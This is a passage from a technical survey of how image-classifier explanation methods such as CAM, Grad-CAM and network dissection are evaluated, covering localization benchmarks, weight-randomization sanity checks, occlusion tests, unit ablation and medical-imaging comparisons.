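| VGG-16, original | Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.4 |
| GoogLeNet, original | CAM or Grad-CAM | 60.09 | 49.34 | 31.9 |
| GoogLeNet-GAP, with a 14×14 grid | CAM | 56.40 | 43.00 | 35.0 |
| AlexNet, rebuilt with two more layers | CAM | 63.75 | 49.53 | 44.9 |
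| AlexNet, original | Grad-CAM | 68.3 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM must get the same score on the original GoogLeNet if they use the same cut-off, because their maps there differ only by a constant factor and the ReLU. When the cut-off is a fraction of the map's maximum, the constant factor doesn't change which pixels exceed it, and the ReLU changes only negative values, which are below the cut-off anyway.

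On VGG-16, Grad-CAM scores 0.69 points better than CAM on the top-1 test and 1.27 points worse on the top-5 test. Its top-1 lead comes from a more accurate classifier. The network used with Grad-CAM classified 69.6 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 66.6 percent for the rebuilt network that CAM needs. Grad-CAM got both class and box right for 43.5 percent of the photographs, and CAM for 42.8 percent. Among correctly classified photographs, CAM's box was therefore right slightly more often, in 64 percent of cases compared with 62 percent for Grad-CAM.

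By the same calculation, GoogLeNet's box was right in 59 percent of the correctly classified photographs with a 7×7 grid and in 67 percent with the finer 14×14 grid. This improvement more than made up for the lost classification accuracy.

On AlexNet, CAM's top-1 localization error is 4.6 points lower than Grad-CAM's, and the two classifiers are about equally accurate. But CAM uses a rebuilt AlexNet that has extra layers and was trained with average pooling, so the comparison is between two networks as well as two maps. The lower error therefore doesn't prove that CAM explains a given network better.

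Networks trained with boxes do better. On ImageNet's test images, GoogLeNet-GAP had a top-5 error of 42.9 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for a GoogLeNet and 34.2 percent for an AlexNet that were both trained with boxes. Zhou and colleagues then reduced their error to 37.1 percent by changing only how they used the five permitted answers. They gave a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third, a strategy they kept because it had helped on the validation images. The improvement of 5.8 points is far larger than the difference between CAM and Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

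Selvaraju and colleagues also used heat maps as starting regions for training a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the network reached an IoU of 49.6 percent with Grad-CAM and 44.6 percent with CAM. The maps again came from different versions of VGG-16, so some of the gain may be due to the classifier.

### The pointing game

The *pointing game* is more lenient than a test with boxes. It takes the highest point of the map for a given class and counts a hit if that point lies on any object of that class. It does not use a cut-off to turn the map into a mask, and a map that marks only a dog's head gets full credit.

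Selvaraju and colleagues made the pointing game harder. They computed maps for the network's five highest-scoring classes and treated a class as rejected if the peak of its map was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was not in the photograph counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent. *c-MWP*, an older method that traces a class score back through the network as a series of probabilities, scored 60.30 percent.

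Part of the ten-point gap may come from the rejections. Selvaraju and colleagues note that c-MWP highlights arbitrary regions for predicted classes that are absent, while Grad-CAM typically does not. The 70.58 percent therefore reflects both pointing at objects that are present and rejecting classes that are absent, so it isn't comparable with hit rates from the ordinary pointing game. Selvaraju and colleagues ran this test on a GoogLeNet, so CAM would presumably have scored the same as Grad-CAM if the network still ended in GAP.

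### How much the ranking depends on cut-offs and tuning

After 2015, several groups tried to improve CAM by making the heat map cover the whole object. Some hid random patches of the training images, and others erased the regions where the heat map was brightest during training, so that the network had to find further evidence. The reported share of photographs with the correct class and box rose from 43.6 to 48.7 percent on ImageNet, and from 49.4 to 62.3 percent on CUB, a collection of 200 bird species.

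Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, concluded that these gains were illusory. One reason was the fixed cut-off, usually 20 percent of the maximum. Suppose a dog spans five cells in a row, with heat-map values of 10, 3, 1.5, 1.2 and 1, and the background cells have a value of 0.2. The cut-off is 2, so only two of the five dog cells pass, and the IoU is 0.4, which counts as an error. Taking the square root of every value keeps the cells in the same order, but the maximum becomes 3.16 and the cut-off 0.63. All five dog cells now pass and the background, at 0.45, does not, so the IoU rises to 1. A cut-off at 8 percent of the maximum would also have given the original map an IoU of 1.

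The other reason was hidden tuning. The newer methods have more settings than CAM, and some groups chose those settings by checking the scores on the test images. A method that supposedly learns without boxes then benefits from them, by an amount that varies from paper to paper.

Choe and colleagues removed both differences. They scored each method at its best cut-off and gave it the true class so that classification errors did not count. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and used the same small set of annotated images to choose among them. The table shows the average over three network designs. The numbers for ImageNet and CUB are the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. OpenImages has outlines instead of boxes, so its score is the average precision of the marked pixels over all cut-offs.

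| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek, the best newer method on average | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Network trained directly on the annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Blob in the centre of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

The best of five newer methods beat CAM by 0.2 points on average, and three of the five did worse than CAM. CAM was also among the methods least sensitive to their settings. The result in the third row is more damaging to the whole line of research, because it was obtained with the same 5 to 10 annotated images per class that the other methods needed for tuning. For the bird photographs, one or two annotated images per class were enough to beat CAM.

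The last row is a baseline for the other scores. The blob is the same for every photograph and doesn't depend on the network, yet it gets more than half of the ImageNet boxes right because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. CAM scores 63.5 percent, only 11 percentage points higher than the blob.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), a follow-up to the study, again found no significant progress since CAM under equal conditions. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) adopted the new scores because the ideal cut-off differs between datasets, networks and methods. But in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), TS-CAM clearly beat CAM on CUB, with a box accuracy of 90.19 percent against 70.40 percent. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, with 66.75 percent for TS-CAM and 64.06 percent for CAM. TS-CAM uses a transformer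 and the CAM results come from a ResNet-50, so the gain isn't evidence of a better way to explain a convolutional network.

The 2024 study also tested tuning without human boxes. With settings and cut-off chosen on validation images that had human boxes, CAM scored 69.20 percent on CUB and 63.88 percent on ImageNet. With boxes from Selective Search, an automatic method that groups similar neighbouring pixels, it scored 22.79 and 45.91 percent, both lower than Choe and colleagues' result for the blob in the centre. Boxes from two other automatic sources worked almost as well as human ones, so the low scores were due to the quality of the Selective Search boxes.

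### When the evidence lies outside the object

All of these tests give a map a higher score for covering the object, but the network learned to predict the class, and the background can be good evidence of it. In an example from Choe and colleagues, water appears in more duck photographs than duck feet do, so a patch of water can be a better sign of a duck than a patch showing its feet.

Suppose the probability that a photograph shows a duck is 0.9 given a patch with the head, 0.6 given water, 0.3 given feet and 0.1 given sky. A heat map that reports these values perfectly still cannot outline the duck, because any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove that a cut-off can separate object from background only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background.

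They treat this as a flaw in the localization task and propose training on more photographs of water without ducks and of ducks with visible feet. But if the network used the water to reach the answer "duck", a map that marks the water explains that answer correctly, even though it loses points.

On the bird photographs in CUB, methods with randomly chosen settings did worse than the blob in the centre in 66 percent of the trials. Choe and colleagues suspect this is because every training image contains a bird. To tell 200 species apart, the network needs only the parts that differ between them. A faithful map might then cover only a patch of the head or wing and fail a test that requires it to cover the whole bird.

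A low score can therefore mean that the network relied on something other than the object and the map shows this correctly, or that the network relied on the object and the map is wrong. The test cannot distinguish these two cases, which need different remedies. A high score doesn't show that a map is faithful either, since the blob in the centre scores 52.5 percent on ImageNet without using the network.

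### Chest X-rays

Medical images allow a more demanding comparison, because specialists can be scored on the same task. A group at Stanford asked two radiologists to draw reference outlines of the findings on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and three other radiologists to outline the same findings independently. In the 2022 results, Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven heat-map methods. But its IoU with the reference outlines was on average 24 percent lower than that of the three radiologists, and its pointing-game hit rate was 29 percent lower.

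The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76 percent lower, and was generally wider for small or complex-shaped findings. A coarse grid would produce that pattern regardless of which parts of the image the network had used. Outlines of disease are also less certain than outlines of dogs. The radiologists' best average IoU for any finding was only 0.72, and for consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice theirs.

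High classification accuracy did not guarantee a good map. The network recognized pacemakers, tubes and other devices with a score of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the peak of the heat map lay on the device in only 36 percent of cases. In the other cases, the network may have relied on other signs, or Grad-CAM may have put the peak in the wrong place.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) tested two newly trained networks on the Stanford benchmark, both trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Grad-CAM peak lay inside the reference outline for 57.5 percent of 520 findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1 percent with a transformer. Radiologists who marked one representative point were right for 88.8 percent.

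Hit rates differed greatly between findings, which the average doesn't show. With DenseNet-121, the peak was in the right place for 96 percent of enlarged hearts at the NIH hospital, but for only 5 percent of cases of pleural thickening (thickening of the membrane around the lungs) at two hospitals in Hanoi. An enlarged heart takes up a large area in a predictable position, so a high hit rate there is weaker evidence that the map reflected how the network reached its answer.

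Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a sensible-looking map is a sign of a correct answer, which is how hospitals would want to use it. For each heat map they computed the share of the heat inside the chest region and divided it by the share of the image that the region covers. If the chest fills half of the image and contains 80 percent of the heat, the result is 1.6. They then measured how well this number separated correct alarms from false ones, where 0.5 means no better than chance, and compared it with the network's own confidence. The results for DenseNet-121 were:

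| Hospital | Heat concentrated on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, where the network was trained | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The position of the heat helped only in Hanoi, and even there confidence was the better guide. In Hanoi, 57 percent of the network's alarms were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42 percent, and keeping the half with the most concentrated heat reduced it to 50 percent. Combining the two measures was no better than using confidence alone and could be worse. At the NIH hospital, more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so a formula fitted there treated concentration as a sign that an alarm was false. That formula lowered the score in Hanoi by 0.023, because more concentrated maps were less often wrong there.

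Chapagai and colleagues point out that in a network with GAP, the map only rearranges the class score, so it isn't independent evidence of whether the score is right. If the network mistakes a rib for a nodule, the map will mark the rib and look plausible because the rib is inside the chest.

Some medical results are much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images, and a pointing-game score of 0.91. The maps missed only a few lesions, typically ones that were smaller than 3 millimetres or had low contrast. Because Grad-CAM scored 0.91 on this task and 0.575 on another, it has to be tested on each network and type of image.

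### How many detectors a network has

Network dissection also uses outlines drawn by people, but the scores describe a layer instead of a single explanation. Bau and colleagues compared networks by how many different concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In later counts, DenseNet came between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained on Places had more detectors than the same designs trained on ImageNet.

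Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable units. Layer size probably also contributes, since ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256, and each unit is another chance to match a concept. VGG had the most distinct detectors relative to its number of units, so the ranking is a poor guide to how likely a randomly chosen unit is to have a meaningful name.

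According to Bau and colleagues, Places leads because a scene consists of several objects, so a network that recognizes bedrooms benefits from units for beds and lamps. Broden's vocabulary may exaggerate the difference. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, but a unit that responds to one breed can at best be labeled "dog", so ten such units would add only one concept to the count.

The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. Bau and colleagues examined AlexNet-type networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that had learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since its input contains no colour.

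*Network Dissection* compares versions of AlexNet trained on Places under different conditions to isolate the effect of each. Three runs with different random starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Without *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

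*Batch normalization* rescales each unit's values during training to a common average and spread, which speeds up learning. The network trained with it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 50.5 against 50.0 percent, but had far fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to spread a concept over several units. The network would then still hold the information, but a method that examines one unit at a time would miss it. A low detector count therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks human concepts.

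Bau and colleagues also widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers with GAP and a linear layer. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point, while the number of distinct concepts with a detector rose considerably. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase that number. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it classify scenes. Broden's limited vocabulary could also keep the count low.

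Networks with more object detectors tend to perform better on new tasks. Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layers of their networks to classify photographs of 40 human actions, and found a positive correlation between the number of object detectors and accuracy. But the most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than the ResNet-152 trained on Places.

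## Experiments that alter the network or its input

Experiments come closer to showing whether a network used the region marked by a heat map than the map's overlap with a hand-drawn outline, which cannot show this. A researcher changes the weights, covers part of the photograph or switches off a unit, and checks whether the explanation changes as it should. Grad-CAM's heat maps respond to changes in the weights, but they can highlight areas that had no influence on the answer. For network dissection, experiments support labeling single units, and removing a few of them can ruin the recognition of one class, though a unit's label predicts only part of that damage.

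### Randomizing the weights

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. In a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird, and the outline can look like an explanation of why a classifier answered "bird", even though no classifier was involved. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests to detect heat-map methods that behave this way.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the heat maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights progressively from the class scores down to the first layer, in 17 steps for Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. If a map stays the same throughout, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

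The second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM's maps changed when the network's weights were randomized and when it was trained on shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, the maps also became more disconnected. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the weights were randomized.

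The living room example shows why Grad-CAM reacts to random weights. If −0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 replace the learned weights of 1, 0.8 and −0.5 for sofa, lamp and sky, the values for the sofa, which was the brightest region, become negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. The lamp now peaks at 4.5, and the sky appears with values of up to 0.8. The bird's outline survives with the two guided methods because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image whatever the weights are.

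The measurements are less clear-cut than the verdict that Grad-CAM passed. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness and pattern of small patches. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and SSIM treats two patches with hardly any variation as having the same pattern.

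Applied papers now use the randomization test as a routine check. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a small network for classifying plant diseases, randomized the weights of the classifier and the network's last stage. The Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform and no longer matched the leaf. This shows that Grad-CAM was not just detecting edges in the image, but a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network used them.

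### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images distorts the result. If a picture contains a single object, a random network may respond mainly to that object, and the correct map for the trained network covers it too. In that case, similar maps from the two networks are not evidence against the method.

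Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct region was known and differed from what a random network would respond to. In one task, each picture combined two small photographs from ImageNet, and only one of them determined the label. A picture of an espresso beside a baboon, for example, was labeled "espresso". Guided backpropagation marked both photographs when the network was random but only the espresso after training. It had failed the original test but passed this one, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods. They did not run Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM.

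Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. One is that pure noise gets an excellent score. The part of SSIM that compares the patterns of two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero, so the result is close to zero, which counts as a large change. A method can therefore improve its score by producing noisier maps.

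The other problem is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. In the living room example, 14 of the 25 cells have no activation in any unit, so they stay at zero whatever weights follow. A faithful map must therefore keep that part of its pattern. ResNet changes even less, because part of the signal bypasses the random weights in each block. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

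They also found that guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods when they randomized weights, but much better when they covered parts of the image. So the randomization test can identify a method whose output doesn't depend on the network's weights, but it is a poor way to rank methods whose output does.

### Covering parts of the image

If a region matters to a class score, covering it should lower the score. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, recorded how the score changed, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each heat map. The correlation is 1 if the patches have the same order in the heat map as in the score changes, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

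| Method | Rank correlation with the effect of covering |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods, but all of these correlations are low. With only four patches, a map that swaps the most important patch with the third most important has a correlation of 0.2.

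The difference between the Grad-CAM and CAM scores is also hard to attribute to the methods. CAM's 0.208 presumably comes from a rebuilt network, so the difference may be due more to the networks than to the formulas.

Covering patches is also an imperfect standard. A photograph with a blank square is unlike the training images, so the score may change because the picture looks odd. Covering can also understate a region's importance. If either of two lamps in a room is enough for a high score, covering one changes the score little, even though the network responded to both. Guided Grad-CAM ranked first in this test but barely changed when the network's weights were randomized, so at least one of the two tests is misleading about it.

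A more common version of the test removes or restores pixels in order of heat. *Deletion* starts with the full photograph and removes the hottest pixels first, so the network's confidence should fall quickly. *Insertion* starts with the image content removed and restores the hottest pixels first, so confidence should rise quickly. The score is the area under the confidence curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

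A random order provides the baseline. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which classifies trees by their bark, reports a deletion score of 0.298 for Grad-CAM and 0.342 for a random order over 200 photographs, and insertion scores of 0.476 and 0.354. The paper attributes the modest differences to evidence that is spread across the trunk. For the leaves in *AgroVisNet*, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ scored 0.932 and 0.925 on insertion, compared with 0.902 for a random order. The paper concludes that the highlighted region is sufficient to support the decision, but random pixels did almost as well, so the result is little evidence that the region was special.

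Selvaraju and colleagues also added *adversarial noise* to photographs, which consists of pixel changes too small for people to notice but chosen to mislead the network. In one photograph of a dog and a cat, the probability of "boxer" fell from 0.4 to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "airliner" rose above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, which is useful for finding objects. It is less useful for explaining the network's answer, because the map for "boxer" does not show that the network had almost ruled out that class. This is partly because rescaling the map removes information about the strength of the evidence.

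### A network cut off from part of the image

Covering a patch gives only an estimate of what the network used. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) instead built a network that could not use the bottom of the image, so any part of it that a heatmap highlighted had to be an error.

They started from VGG-16 and removed the last pooling layer, which left activation maps of 14×14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set all weights for the lowest nine rows of cells to zero, then trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. Cells in the upper five rows depend on wide windows of pixels that reach further down the photograph, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent of the image, had no influence at all. The network still classified 66.5 percent of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for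 the same design without the zeroed weights.

Each test image had one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind at the bottom. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assembled 100 images from pairs of ImageNet photographs and made another 100 with an image generator. They measured the strength of the heat as the square root of the sum of its squared values. The table gives the strength in the unused area as a percentage of the strength in the whole map.

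| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

An evenly coloured map would score about 49 percent, so Grad-CAM put less heat in the unused area than elsewhere. A ratio of 22.7 percent corresponds to only about 5 percent of the map's squared values. But the correct figure is zero, and a viewer would have thought the second animal was part of the evidence.

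Grad-CAM makes this error because it applies a single number to each activation map, including the disconnected cells. HiResCAM avoids it because the gradient in those cells is zero. The other methods in the table also use one number per activation map, whether or not they calculate it from gradients.

HiResCAM got a perfect score, but its map was blank in the lower 61 percent of the image, although only 24 percent of the image had no influence on the class score. The other pixels in the blank area affected the class score through the windows of higher cells, and HiResCAM assigns that effect to those cells.

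Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for an untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. If the network has more than 20 filters and the linear layer has no connection to the lower half of the activation maps, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not black. Because the weights are random, the sum before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is above zero.

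The experiment refutes the general claim that a region highlighted by Grad-CAM must have contributed to the score. It does not contradict the proof that Grad-CAM is exact for the last activation maps before global average pooling (GAP), where no position is cut off. Grad-CAM also passes the randomization test, so passing that test does not guarantee that the highlighted regions contributed to the score.

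### Rotating the units

Network dissection needs a different kind of experiment because it labels units rather than regions. A layer's activations in one cell form a list of numbers, one per unit, but a list of mixtures of those units could hold the same information. Bau and colleagues asked whether individual units match human concepts more often than random mixtures do.

Consider a layer with only a lamp unit, with activation l, and a sofa unit, with activation s. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

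u = (l + s)/√2 and v = (s − l)/√2

After the rotation, u responds equally to lamps and sofas, while v rises with sofas and falls with lamps, so neither can be accurately labelled "lamp" or "sofa". The rotation loses no information, because l can be recovered exactly as (u − v)/√2. If the next layer first reverses the rotation, every class score stays the same.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, while the network's accuracy was unchanged by construction. They also tested partial rotations and found that the count fell as the rotation increased.

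If concepts were equally easy to find in all directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts had a detector but not how many. The result therefore justifies naming single units instead of arbitrary mixtures. It does not show that single units are the best choice, because it compares them only with random blends of all 256 units. Fong and Vedaldi's combinations, which were trained to match a concept, usually beat the best single unit. The rotation also does not show that a network needs nameable units, because the rotated version classifies equally well without most of them.

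### Switching units off

To find out whether a network relies on a unit, researchers set its output to zero and measure the loss of accuracy. The first large results seemed to count against the study of single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favoured one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

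Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.5. The value is 1 if the unit responds to only one class.

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from removing it. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. They warned that methods based on highly selective units might be misleading. However, they measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as "lamp", so their result does not directly test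 the labels from network dissection.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. Removing a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points.

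With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in accuracy on one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points. This explains much of the apparent conflict, but less of it for CIFAR-10, where the same drop in one of ten classes would lower the average by 2.3 points. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that single removals are also hard to interpret because other classes may gain accuracy when one loses it, and because several units may carry the same information.

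For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst result among 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random mixtures of units, using the same kind of rotation as in the dissection study. This lowered the worst-hit class's accuracy less than removing single units did, so individual units do specialize in particular classes.

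Removing several units at once shows more clearly that a class depends on particular units. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. They measured how accurately the network told one class from all the others, giving both sides equal weight so that guessing scores 50 percent. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced this accuracy on the training images, then measured accuracy on separate validation images.

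| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last column is for the ordinary task of choosing among 365 classes, where guessing scores 0.27 percent. The network recognized most ski resorts with only 20 units, and did little better than guessing without them. On average across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

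The size of the loss depends partly on how researchers remove a unit. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that removal cannot show whether a network needed to develop such a unit, because the network learned its later weights while the unit was present. To study that question, Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training. In a follow-up, they found that networks with less selective units were more robust to natural corruptions of the images.

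### Whether a label predicts the damage

The four most important units for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels make sense, but Bau and colleagues identified the units first and judged the labels afterwards. Many outdoor labels would have seemed to fit, so the example is weak evidence that the labels predict anything.

Zhou and colleagues had already run a better test in 2018. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with all 1,198 concepts, which class would lose the most accuracy without that unit. The classifier learned from units in three AlexNets with different random starting weights and was tested on units in two others. It was right for 38.67 percent of the units, compared with about 0.3 percent for a random choice among 365 classes. Measures based on how the unit responds to the classes themselves did no better, at 38.28 and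 38.08 percent.

Concept scores therefore carry information about what a unit is for. Some of the wrong predictions may also be nearly right, since a bed unit matters to both bedrooms and youth hostels. But the classifier used all of a unit's IoU scores, while a reader of a dissection report sees only the top label. The test does not measure how well that label alone would predict the loss.

Two studies found different relationships between a unit's IoU and its importance. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing units with a higher IoU tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-hit class but less overall. In the VGG-16, the units that ranked among the four most important for many classes had the highest IoU. The studies used different networks and defined importance differently, so they don't settle whether units with a high IoU matter more than others.

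### Which claims the tests can refute

Tests of heat maps and tests of units provide almost independent evidence. Rotating a layer removes most of its detectors but leaves every CAM and Grad-CAM map unchanged. In CAM, each cell's value is the sum of the products of weights and activations, which does not change when both are rotated in the same way. A heat map can therefore be exact even when no unit has a sensible name. Grad-CAM can also misplace the evidence for a class when a unit has a good name and a proven effect on that class.

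| Test | Claim that a bad result refutes | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The map depends on what the network learned | Whether the map represents it correctly |
| Covered patches | The hottest regions affect the score most | Whether the network treats covered images normally |
| Disconnected region | Every highlighted region influenced the score | Whether the other regions have the right values |
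| Rotated units | Units match concepts better than random mixtures do | Whether the network relies on those units |
| Removed units | The network needs this unit to recognize the class | Whether the unit's name is right |

Experiments that remove a unit usually measure the average loss over many photographs, whereas a heat map concerns one photograph. The bed unit can be important for "bedroom" on average without contributing to the score of a particular bedroom photograph, such as one where the bed is out of view.

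### Images with a known answer

In ordinary photographs, it is unclear which pixels a network should have used, since water can be good evidence for a duck. Researchers can avoid this problem by making images in which only one region indicates the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses six classes, which are filled or empty circles, squares and triangles, and places them on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All the classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds that were not in the training set. The background therefore gives no clue to the class, so an accurate network has to rely on the shape.

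This design complements the disconnected network by using shapes to show where evidence must be. Taimeskhanov and colleagues knew only where it could not be. Some ambiguity remains, because a network may recognize a square from one corner. A faithful map would then mark only that corner and lose points for missing the rest of the outline.

*AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes a more realistic benchmark, CLEVR-XAI. Each computer-generated scene comes with a question and a mask of the objects that the question concerns. The mask marks what the network should have used, but the network may have used something else if it answered wrongly or guessed from the wording of the question.

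Concept names are harder to test in this way. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used bird photographs in which people had recorded the visible features and their positions, so the correct answers came from annotation rather than from a planted cue. They tested *post-hoc concept bottleneck models*, which convert a trained network's averaged activations into concept values and classify the image from those values alone. Each concept contributes its value times a weight to the class score. The concept's heat map is a CAM that uses the concept's direction in place of the class weights.

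The concepts with the largest contributions were often absent from the photograph. When they were present, the heat map often covered the whole bird or marked the wrong part. Aysel and colleagues attribute this partly to features that naturally occur together, which makes it hard to learn a separate direction for each. The contributions are computed correctly but labelled with the wrong concepts, as with the armchair that Interpretable Basis Decomposition could find in a room without one.

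## What human raters could and could not tell from the explanations

Raters preferred explanations with named concepts to plain heat maps, and with some explanations they could tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Results were weaker when people had to use a heat map for a task. Grad-CAM helped them predict the answers of a network that judged animals by their background, but not those of a network that often confused two kinds of fox. In another study, people who saw Grad-CAM maps accepted most of the network's wrong answers.

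### One study with all three methods

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues ran a rater study to test Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), their method of splitting a class score into named concepts. The study also included CAM, Grad-CAM and network dissection. The explanations were for predictions by ResNet-50, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and AlexNet, all trained on the 365 scene categories of Places. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw two explanations of the same prediction for the same photograph, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable.

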